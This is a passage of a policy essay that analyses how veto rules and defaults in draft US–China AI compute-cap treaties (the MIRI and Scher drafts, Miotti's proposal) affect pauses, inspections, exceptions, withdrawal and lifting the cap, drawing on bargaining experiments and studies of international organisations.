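Real negotiators have more options than these voters, who can choose between only two policies and cannot pay each other. A and B could compromise on the level of the cap, trade the cap for something else or include a way out in the treaty. The figure of 0.04 per cent is therefore not a forecast for AI. A lasting default can also reassure a state that does not know which side of a future dispute it will be on. If A and B expected to take turns in the lead, each might accept limits on its own lead in return for limits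 on its rival's.

Outside the models, the Security Council provides some evidence of this reluctance. Galbraith observed that its members can be wary of resolutions that are hard to undo. Galbraith also cites research finding that China and Russia believed NATO had misapplied the 2011 resolution authorising force in Libya, and that this belief influenced their later votes on Syria. They may have had other reasons to protect the Syrian government, so Libya may not explain all of their vetoes.

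When a resolution is easier to end, states risk less by agreeing to it. Doubtful members can also gain influence over how other states carry out the resolution, because those states have to take the threat of termination seriously. But Galbraith notes that supporters may prefer no resolution to one that a single opponent can end.

### A veto player in the laboratory

In *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, Nunnari (2021) tested how people bargain when one member has a veto and each agreement becomes the next default. He put 96 students at the University of California, San Diego, in committees of three. Each committee divided 60 units, worth $2, in every round, starting from a random division. One member's proposal, chosen at random, went to a vote and passed if the veto player and at least one other member supported it. Otherwise the previous round's division stayed in place.

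After each round, a die roll determined whether the game continued. The probability of continuing was one half in half of the sessions and three-quarters in the others. The higher probability gave players more reason to think about the future, and Nunnari calls the two groups low-patience and high-patience committees. His theory predicts that the veto player's share will rise toward the whole amount, more slowly when players are more patient.

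The students broadly behaved as predicted. The veto player's average share rose from round to round, but more slowly in the high-patience committees. Once the veto player had at least two-thirds of the money, the division carried over to the next round 97 or 98 per cent of the time. The veto player could accept gains and block losses, so each gain became the minimum for later rounds.

The other members could still demand something in return. When a veto player's proposal passed, whichever of the other two members did better gained an average of 9.0 units in the high-patience committees and 5.8 in the low-patience ones. This fits the theory, in which members who care more about future rounds want more compensation for accepting a worse default. The theory also predicted that divisions giving everyone at least a quarter of the money would be replaced at once, but the students kept 80 per cent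 of them into the next round in the high-patience committees and 55 per cent in the low-patience ones.

The experiment shows how a lasting default can strengthen a veto player, but not whether states would refuse to create such a default. The students could not decline to join the committee, and each committee had one veto player instead of two. The results are more relevant to countries that would have no veto in an AI agency. If the agency divided benefits, such as access to approved AI models, these countries might worry that American and Chinese shares would only grow.

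In Nunnari's theory, a veto player that can never make proposals keeps the share it started with, though he did not test this in the laboratory. As a partial remedy, an agency could let only its Director-General or members without vetoes propose changes, which would also make joining less risky for small states.

### The value of a promise that lasts

A cap that is easy to end can also deter states from joining. Suppose that B has to close several data centres to join, which lowers its payoff by 3.5. In the original example, B then expects 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 from a permanent cap but 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 from one that lapses. B would refuse the lapsing cap because it would give up the data centres for a restriction that A could soon end. A expects 3 from the lapsing cap, so it could still persuade B to join with a payment worth 1, but the two would have to agree on that payment.

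A cap that is hard to reverse is a more credible promise, and the promise matters most when a state has to give up something it cannot get back. Some leaders may also want to bind their successors. If the loss of 8 fell on a future government with different priorities, today's leaders might see that as a reason to lock in the cap. Galbraith mentions domestic politics among the reasons a government might accept a resolution that is harder to end.

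Veto players can help a reform pass as well as protect it afterwards. In *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*, Gehlbach and Malesky (2007) accept that adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, but argue that it can still produce a larger change if all the players want to move in the same direction and the new one wants to go further and controls the proposals.

In the bargaining example, an accident persuades the United States that a default cap of 10²⁹ FLOP is too loose. If the United States alone set the cap for both countries, it would choose 10²⁷. But if China had a veto and made the proposal, it could get a cap of 10²⁵, and its veto would then prevent any loosening.

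Gehlbach and Malesky tested their argument on 282 yearly observations from 24 countries in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. They scored economic reform from 0, for an unreformed socialist economy, to 100. In countries that had barely started reforming, a typical increase in the number and strength of veto players was associated with about two extra points of change a year, roughly half the average yearly change. Once a country's score passed 43 to 51, depending on the calculation, more veto players were associated with less change.

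They conclude that the institutions that make a reform possible may also make it hard to reverse. The evidence supports this only indirectly, because they measured the size of each change but not its direction. Slower change in reformed countries could therefore mean that veto players prevented reversals, blocked further reforms or both. They also assumed, without measuring it, that supporters of reform often controlled the proposals.

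The study's condition that the parties agree on the direction of change is hard to meet for AI. After communism collapsed, many politicians agreed that the old system could not last, whereas the United States and China would have to agree that developers now have too much freedom to train models. If they did agree, vetoes would not necessarily prevent a cap, but the two countries would still have to overcome the fear of being unable to undo it. States can also withdraw from a treaty, which has no equivalent in the countries studied, because a parliament that dislikes a reform cannot leave the country.

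### What binds a state that can leave

Governments can escape an entrenched rule by withdrawing from the treaty, as Japan did from the Whaling Commission, or by openly breaking it. Withdrawal from most treaties frees only the state that leaves. In a treaty between two leading AI powers, one withdrawal would in practice end the limit for both, because the remaining state would have little reason to restrain itself alone.

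An exit clause makes a permanent cap easier to accept. Suppose the later period in the original example lasts ten years, with its gains and losses spread evenly. Suppose also that A can leave after giving notice but obeys the cap until the notice expires. A gives notice as soon as the bad case arises.

| Terms of the cap | A expects | B expects | Does A sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses unless both renew it | +3.0 | +3.0 | Yes |
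| Permanent, one year's notice to leave | +2.6 | +3.1 | Yes |
| Permanent, four years' notice to leave | +1.4 | +3.4 | Yes |
| Permanent, eight years' notice to leave | −0.2 | +3.8 | No |
| Permanent, no way to leave | −1.0 | +4.0 | No |

A longer notice period gives B more security. A would ask for a short one if given the choice, but will accept anything up to seven and a half years if the only alternative is no treaty. Even a year's notice would give B time to negotiate or prepare. Without an exit clause, A's only way out might be to breach the treaty, possibly in secret, which would give B no warning.

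The table assumes that A keeps its word during the notice period. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, study the case where nobody can force a government to do so. In their model, governments repeatedly decide whether to act together, and the action works only if all of them take part. A government complies only if the immediate gain from defecting is smaller than the value of the future cooperation it would lose.

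They illustrate the problem with two states. Joint action gives each state a benefit of 1, but it also imposes a burden of 0.5 on a state that favours it and 1.2 on one that opposes it. If only one state is in favour, joint action leaves that state 0.5 better off and the other 0.2 worse off. The total is positive, so over many decisions both states would do better if they acted whenever either wanted to. But whenever only one wanted to act, the other would be better off breaking the agreement.

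Suppose the two states make one such decision a year, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose it. If they always act when either wants to, each gains 0.2 a year on average, compared with 0.125 if they act only when both want to. Suppose also that a breach would end all cooperation, and that each state values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's. Future cooperation is then worth 1.8 to each state, so a state will go along with a decision that makes it 0.2 worse off but defy one that makes it more than 1.8 worse off.

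If the future matters less to members, because governments change often or decisions are rare, unanimity is the best rule they can sustain. Maggi and Morelli find that in intermediate cases it is sometimes best to require unanimity for high-stakes decisions and a majority for minor ones. They also find majority voting easier to sustain among states with similar interests. An AI cap is a high-stakes issue between rivals, so their argument supports requiring both American and Chinese consent before a cap takes effect.

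It does not support a requirement that both consent before the cap can end. A veto over adopting a rule needs no enforcement, because no state has to act against its own interest when a new rule requires everyone's agreement. But a veto over repeal needs enforcement, because a state that wants the rule gone has to go on obeying it, just like a state that has lost a majority vote.

The model also assumes that states do not know in advance which side of each issue they will be on. The United States and China would have some idea, particularly about which of them was ahead. A government that expected its next AI system to give it a decisive advantage might care very little about future cooperation, in which case the threat of losing that cooperation would deter it least when it was most tempted to break the cap.

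Raising the penalty for leaving only partly solves this problem. In the original example, A will sign only if the penalty is at most 6, because its expected gain is 3 and it has an even chance of wanting to leave. But once the bad case arises, A will stay only if the penalty is at least 8, so no single penalty can both persuade A to sign and stop it from leaving.

The result changes if A thinks the bad case is unlikely. If A puts its probability at 20 per cent, it expects 2 + 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 2 from a cap that it can never leave, so it would sign even if the penalty for leaving were above 8. An entrenched cap can therefore hold a state in circumstances that the state thought improbable or did not foresee when it signed. It is much less likely to hold a state in circumstances that the state expected, because the state would have refused the cap or insisted on a way out.

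Diplomatic criticism alone would not amount to a penalty of that size. B could hold a deposit from A, or the two could use chips that fall back to stricter limits unless both states approve new rules, as Aarne and Petrie propose. A could not escape those limits just by announcing its withdrawal, although it might build other chips or learn to disable the controls. Its government would probably also see the chips as a serious reason not to sign.

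Even with weaker penalties, the treaty's default affects how a state leaves. A state can let a renewable cap expire, but to leave a permanent one it must give notice and reasons, so a rival and domestic critics have time to respond. Those steps could matter a great deal to a government that was undecided about the cap, but very little to one that believed it was about to win the race.

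## Where draft AI agreements put the default

Several draft AI treaties exist, and each contains defaults, intentionally or not. The most detailed is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, in which the United States and China form the Executive Council. Other states could join the council later, though MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says the council may "ultimately" consist of just those two.

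Council proposals pass only by consensus. Each member can also veto decisions of the technical body, the agency's expert staff. The table applies these two rules to the main decisions in the draft.

| Decision | If the two states disagree | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Make an exception for a run above 10²⁴ FLOP | The run stays banned | The stricter state |
| Approve a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The run does not start | The stricter state |
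| Let one member sell chip-making equipment to another | No sale | The stricter state |
| Pause a run under way | The run continues | The looser state |
| Keep an emergency cut in the cap | The old cap returns after 30 days | The looser state |
| Limit yearly production of AI chips | No limit | The looser state |
| Inspect a suspected site | Inspectors stay out | The looser state |
| Find that a state broke the treaty | No finding | The accused state |
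| Change the cap or the text for good | Both stay as they are | Whoever prefers them |

If members disagree, a developer or government that needs permission doesn't get it, and the agency takes no action against anyone. The clauses on chips contain both defaults. A member that wants to buy chip-making equipment from another needs the consent of the whole council, so one state can block the sale. The council may also limit how many AI chips the world's factories make each year, to stop a state from stockpiling them, leaving the treaty and racing ahead. This also needs consensus, so one state can keep production unlimited.

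Disagreement could also weaken the agency, though the bans would survive a long dispute better than the staff who could tighten them. The council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and nothing in the draft keeps an outgoing Director-General in office until the members agree on a successor. Either state could leave the post empty by blocking a successor, as the United States did with the WTO's judges. Only the Director-General can order an emergency cut in the cap, so nobody could order one while the post was empty. Either state could also block the budget, which the council adopts. But the inspectors who approve runs represent the two governments, so they could keep refusing runs even if the agency had no Director-General and no money.

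### Stopping a run that has started

The United States could veto a pause of an American run, and China could probably veto the decision to resume the run, since a pause lasts until the technical body decides that resuming is safe. If the United States accepted a pause that it expected to last a week, China could make it permanent. The safest course for the United States would be to veto every pause on the first day, even one it thought justified.

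A short pause that nobody could veto would avoid this. If it ended after, say, fourteen days unless both states extended it, the United States would know the most it could lose, and China would have two weeks to examine the model and make its case.

The power to pause would most affect countries outside the council. Britain, for example, could not veto an order to pause a British run, though it might persuade the United States to veto it. An order to pause a whole class of runs would probably affect both American and Chinese developers, and either government could cancel it for everyone.

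China could also respond to an American veto by having its inspectors refuse to approve any new medium-sized American run until the United States honoured the pause. The United States could retaliate in kind. China's threat works only if the next few runs matter more to the United States than the one already under way.

Chinese inspectors could also approve a run on the condition that it stop at set points and restart only if both sides approve again. Disagreement at any stop would then end the run. Scher and colleagues do not propose such stops, but their draft does not rule them out.

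Planned stops also suit large clusters, which train quickly. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100 chips need about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 10,000 need about 28 hours, and 100,000 need less than three hours. On the largest clusters, a permitted run could finish before the technical body had seen anything to worry about. A pause order would then come too late even if nobody could veto it, so almost all the control comes from approval before the run starts.

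### Inspecting a rival

A challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole council, and the draft does not exclude a member that is under suspicion. If China asked to inspect a site in Nevada, the United States could refuse. Either state could also block an inspection of an ally. Even after the council agreed, the inspected country and the requesting country would both have to approve the inspectors.

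Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, but the convention has the opposite default. An inspection requested by one state goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the convention's Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. Neither that state nor the one under suspicion votes. No state had requested such an inspection by 2025, so nobody knows whether a great power would admit the inspectors. But a great power that refused would be breaking the convention, whereas under the AI draft it would only be using its veto.

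The agency would have other sources of information. Inspectors and cameras would watch the declared data centres continuously, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, which would also run their own checks. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. These measures would work best against large sites. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s fairly easily, are unsure about one of 1,000, and think one of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A cluster of 1,000 could reach the cap in 12 days and ten times the cap in about four months. The veto over inspections therefore does the most harm when a suspected cluster is small enough that satellites become unreliable and a visit would settle the question.

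A state that could not get an inspection would have to decide alone what to do next. It could demand an explanation, which the other state would have to provide within five days. It could ask the council to find a violation, but the accused state could block that finding. Or it could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which start with trade restrictions and sanctions and, as a last resort, can include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and launching military strikes. A state would not need a vote to take these actions, but it would need credible evidence that someone is breaking the treaty's limits in order to build superintelligence. The council would review each action afterwards, and if the United States or China had taken it, that state could block any finding against itself.

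The draft therefore makes an inspection harder to arrange than an attack. Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty contains, and that clear rules about force may deter cheating and prevent abuse. The possibility of a strike might also persuade a suspected state to let inspectors in. That is plausible for a small country but much less so between two nuclear powers, since neither could easily believe the other would bomb its data centres over an unproven suspicion.

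### Whether consensus protects the cap

Scher and colleagues argue that their agreement would be "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds" because any change needs consensus. Consensus does protect against pressure in one country, but it also stops either government from strengthening the cap alone.

Scher and colleagues come close to conceding this when they observe in their commentary that treaties that are hard to amend rely on other means of becoming stronger. Their example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members have never amended but have adapted at a conference every five years. In the AI draft, the other means are revisions by the technical body, which either state can veto, and a review conference every three years, which can assess the treaty but not change it. Either state can therefore veto any lasting change that would tighten the cap. Because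 a fixed cap weakens as training methods improve, a rule that blocks change in both directions tends to favour the state that wants looser limits.

Consensus also doesn't protect against pressure that both governments face. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴, and gpt-oss-120B, an American model from OpenAI trained with about 5 × 10²⁴. Companies in both countries would want the cap raised from the day it took effect. If both governments gave way, they could raise the cap or even delete the ban on superintelligence, because amendments need only the council's consent.

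They could also loosen the limits without amending anything. The technical body may authorise exceptions for work such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An exception stands unless a council member vetoes it, and the draft sets no deadline for the veto. Companies could not rely on an exception that a state could veto years later, but if states could veto only immediately, each exception would be as hard to withdraw as the cap is to change.

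The draft is similarly unclear about ordinary changes to the cap. One article has the technical body propose changes, which suggests that the council must approve them. Another lets the body make changes subject to a veto, which suggests that they take effect unless vetoed. A determined opponent would block a stricter cap under either reading, but a reluctant government might let one through if blocking it meant publicly vetoing a safety measure. Counting silence as consent would therefore probably produce a few more cuts to the cap, though it could also produce a few more increases.

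The thirty-day emergency power raises two more questions, which are when the members' veto starts to apply and whether the Director-General can repeat a cut. If the veto applies from the first day, an emergency cut would last only until one of the members objected. If it applies only after day thirty, the Director-General might order the same cut again on day thirty-one. Neither state could dismiss a Director-General who did this every month, since dismissal requires both. But each could refuse a second term, which would give a Director-General who wanted one good reason not to do it. The founders would have to settle both points in the text, because afterwards one of the two states would gain from leaving them unclear.

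### Majority votes in the earlier draft

MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had no vetoes on the council. It comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of fifteen states, each with one vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have permanent seats, and the other ten members would serve two-year terms.

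| Question | Earlier draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed after 30 days' silence from the agency | Both states' inspectors must approve |
| Keep an emergency cut in the cap | Majority of the council | Both states |
| Approve a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Both states |
| Order a pause | No single state can veto it | Either state can veto it |
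| Make an exception to the training limits | Two-thirds of the council | Either state can veto it |
| Amend the treaty | Every party must accept | Both states |

Under the earlier draft, with all fifteen members voting, eight states could keep a lower cap in force or send inspectors to an American or Chinese site against the wishes of both governments. They could also raise the cap over both governments' objections, and each would then have to worry about what the other might train. The November draft gave up the ability to act against the two countries that matter most, but in return it protected each of them from being outvoted, including by states that wanted looser limits.

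How much was lost in the change depends on whether a great power would have obeyed when outvoted. The United States might have refused an inspection it had voted against, or withdrawn. Maggi and Morelli argue that states comply with majority decisions only when future cooperation is worth more to them than defiance, which suggests that votes against either power would often have failed in practice. The November draft offers an agency that both might join, although it could do little to either without that power's consent. It also involves fewer governments, which Scher and colleagues value because fewer would have to agree to changes in the treaty.

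The earlier draft would have kept some vetoes despite majority rule. The country under inspection could reject individual inspectors. The council needed ten of its fifteen members present to decide anything, so six could block the renewal of an emergency cut by staying away. If everyone attended, blocking it would take eight votes.

The November draft is stricter than the earlier one for medium-sized runs. In the earlier version, a company that heard nothing for thirty days could begin its run. The agency could extend its review as often as it liked, but it had to give notice, and a state could appeal against long delays. An understaffed agency might therefore have approved runs by default, without reading the applications. In the November version, a company cannot begin its run if nobody reads its application.

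The two versions also protect the basic ban on superintelligence differently. Under the draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a council majority could revise the numerical limits with the technical staff, but every party to the treaty would have to accept removing the ban. If the council recommended such an amendment, states would have 90 days to object, and one objection, even from a small country, would keep the ban in place. Under the November draft, the same two governments control both the numerical limits and the ban, so a country that joined because it feared superintelligence could not stop them from permitting it.

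### What happens when a state leaves

Both versions would last indefinitely and let a state withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year, the departing state would have to move every cluster of more than sixteen H100s, along with its equipment for making advanced chips, into custody that the council approved, or permanently disable them. Under the November draft, either member could reject every proposed custodian, and the departing state could then comply only by disabling them. After it left, the others could still take Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

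On paper, this is a much heavier penalty for leaving than earlier arms treaties set. New START, for example, did not require a departing state to surrender its missiles. But a government that left in order to build a powerful AI system would be unlikely to destroy the chips it needed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that a real treaty might include stronger measures, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or locks that open only with several countries' approval, but their own draft leaves these out. Its exit terms might discourage only the governments that take them seriously, since others could sign and later ignore them.

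The November draft also does not provide for a council with only one member left. If the United States withdrew, China could presumably meet the consensus requirement alone and control the cap, the staff and the budget. This gives each country a reason to stay, since leaving would give its rival control of the agency. But a US withdrawal would also give America's allies a strong reason to leave at the same time, and the agency might collapse before China could use its new power.

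### Who would decide that the danger is over

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the limits, including a long record of success in safety research, firm controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project that would build advanced AI cautiously. Political leaders might add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. But the conditions appear only in the explanatory part of the proposal. The treaty's fifteen articles contain none of them and don't name anyone to judge whether the world has met them.

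The council would judge whether the conditions had been met, since it controls the cap. Each state could decide for itself what counted as meeting them, as the permanent members did over the embargo on Iraq.

A cap would also limit the evidence from safety research, because researchers could test a method on permitted models but could not show that it works on a far more capable system if nobody may train one. The draft makes an exception for safety evaluations, but either state can veto its use. A state that wanted the ban to continue could block the experiments that might justify ending it, then object that the evidence was missing.

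*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same main threshold as in the MIRI drafts two years later. It would also explicitly ban human-level AI and superintelligence. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, each government would regulate its own developers, and no foreign inspector would have to approve a run. An international agency would adjust the thresholds and could lift the cap if it acquired compelling evidence that advanced AI could be built and deployed safely.

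The agency would not exist when the treaty took effect, however. Members would only promise to negotiate its creation in good faith. If those talks failed, the ban would continue without the body meant to lift it or lower the threshold. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, which Miotti expected to fall as methods improved. The articles on these meetings contain no voting rule. If members could not agree on a lower threshold, the old one would presumably stay.

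The agency would also research how to control powerful AI, so it would be judging the success of its own work. Its scientists might be the best informed people in the world on the question, but they might also be the most eager to see the next system built. A separate panel would reduce this conflict of interest. The two governments could appoint the panel's scientists when they founded the agency and ask them to publish a finding on each condition, while keeping their vetoes over the cap. A government could still maintain the ban, but it would have to reject a public finding instead of relying on vague conditions. As with the technical staff, the panel's members would have to stay in office until both states agreed on replacements.

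Keeping both vetoes at this stage would still guard against a mistaken release by one government. But the stronger the evidence for a safety claim, the more a lagging rival might want to reject it.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The governments that would form such a council have begun to talk about AI. Chinese and US teams had candid and constructive exchanges on the subject during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House expected the dialogue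 to meet by November.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what he expected from a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen the following week. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command of AI. They had also agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Bessent warned that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide". None of the measures he described would limit what either country may train.

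Nobody can veto or compel an alert through the incident channel, so by default the other government hears nothing unless the country where the incident happened decides to report it. Governments have good reasons to stay silent about an accident that reveals a new capability or a weakness in their security. A duty to report certain events, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, would at least make it a breach to stay silent about them.

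The talks resemble the early part of a plan that Scher and colleagues set out in an appendix. It begins with a joint declaration by the heads of state, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. Secure channels between senior officials would follow, along with yearly confidential reports on powerful AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after those steps. The alert channel fits among the early steps, but Bessent's list included neither the yearly reports nor the advance notice.

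At each step on this path, one government can stop the process by declining to go further. Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Because no cap is in force between the two countries, neither he nor Xi needs a veto to prevent one.
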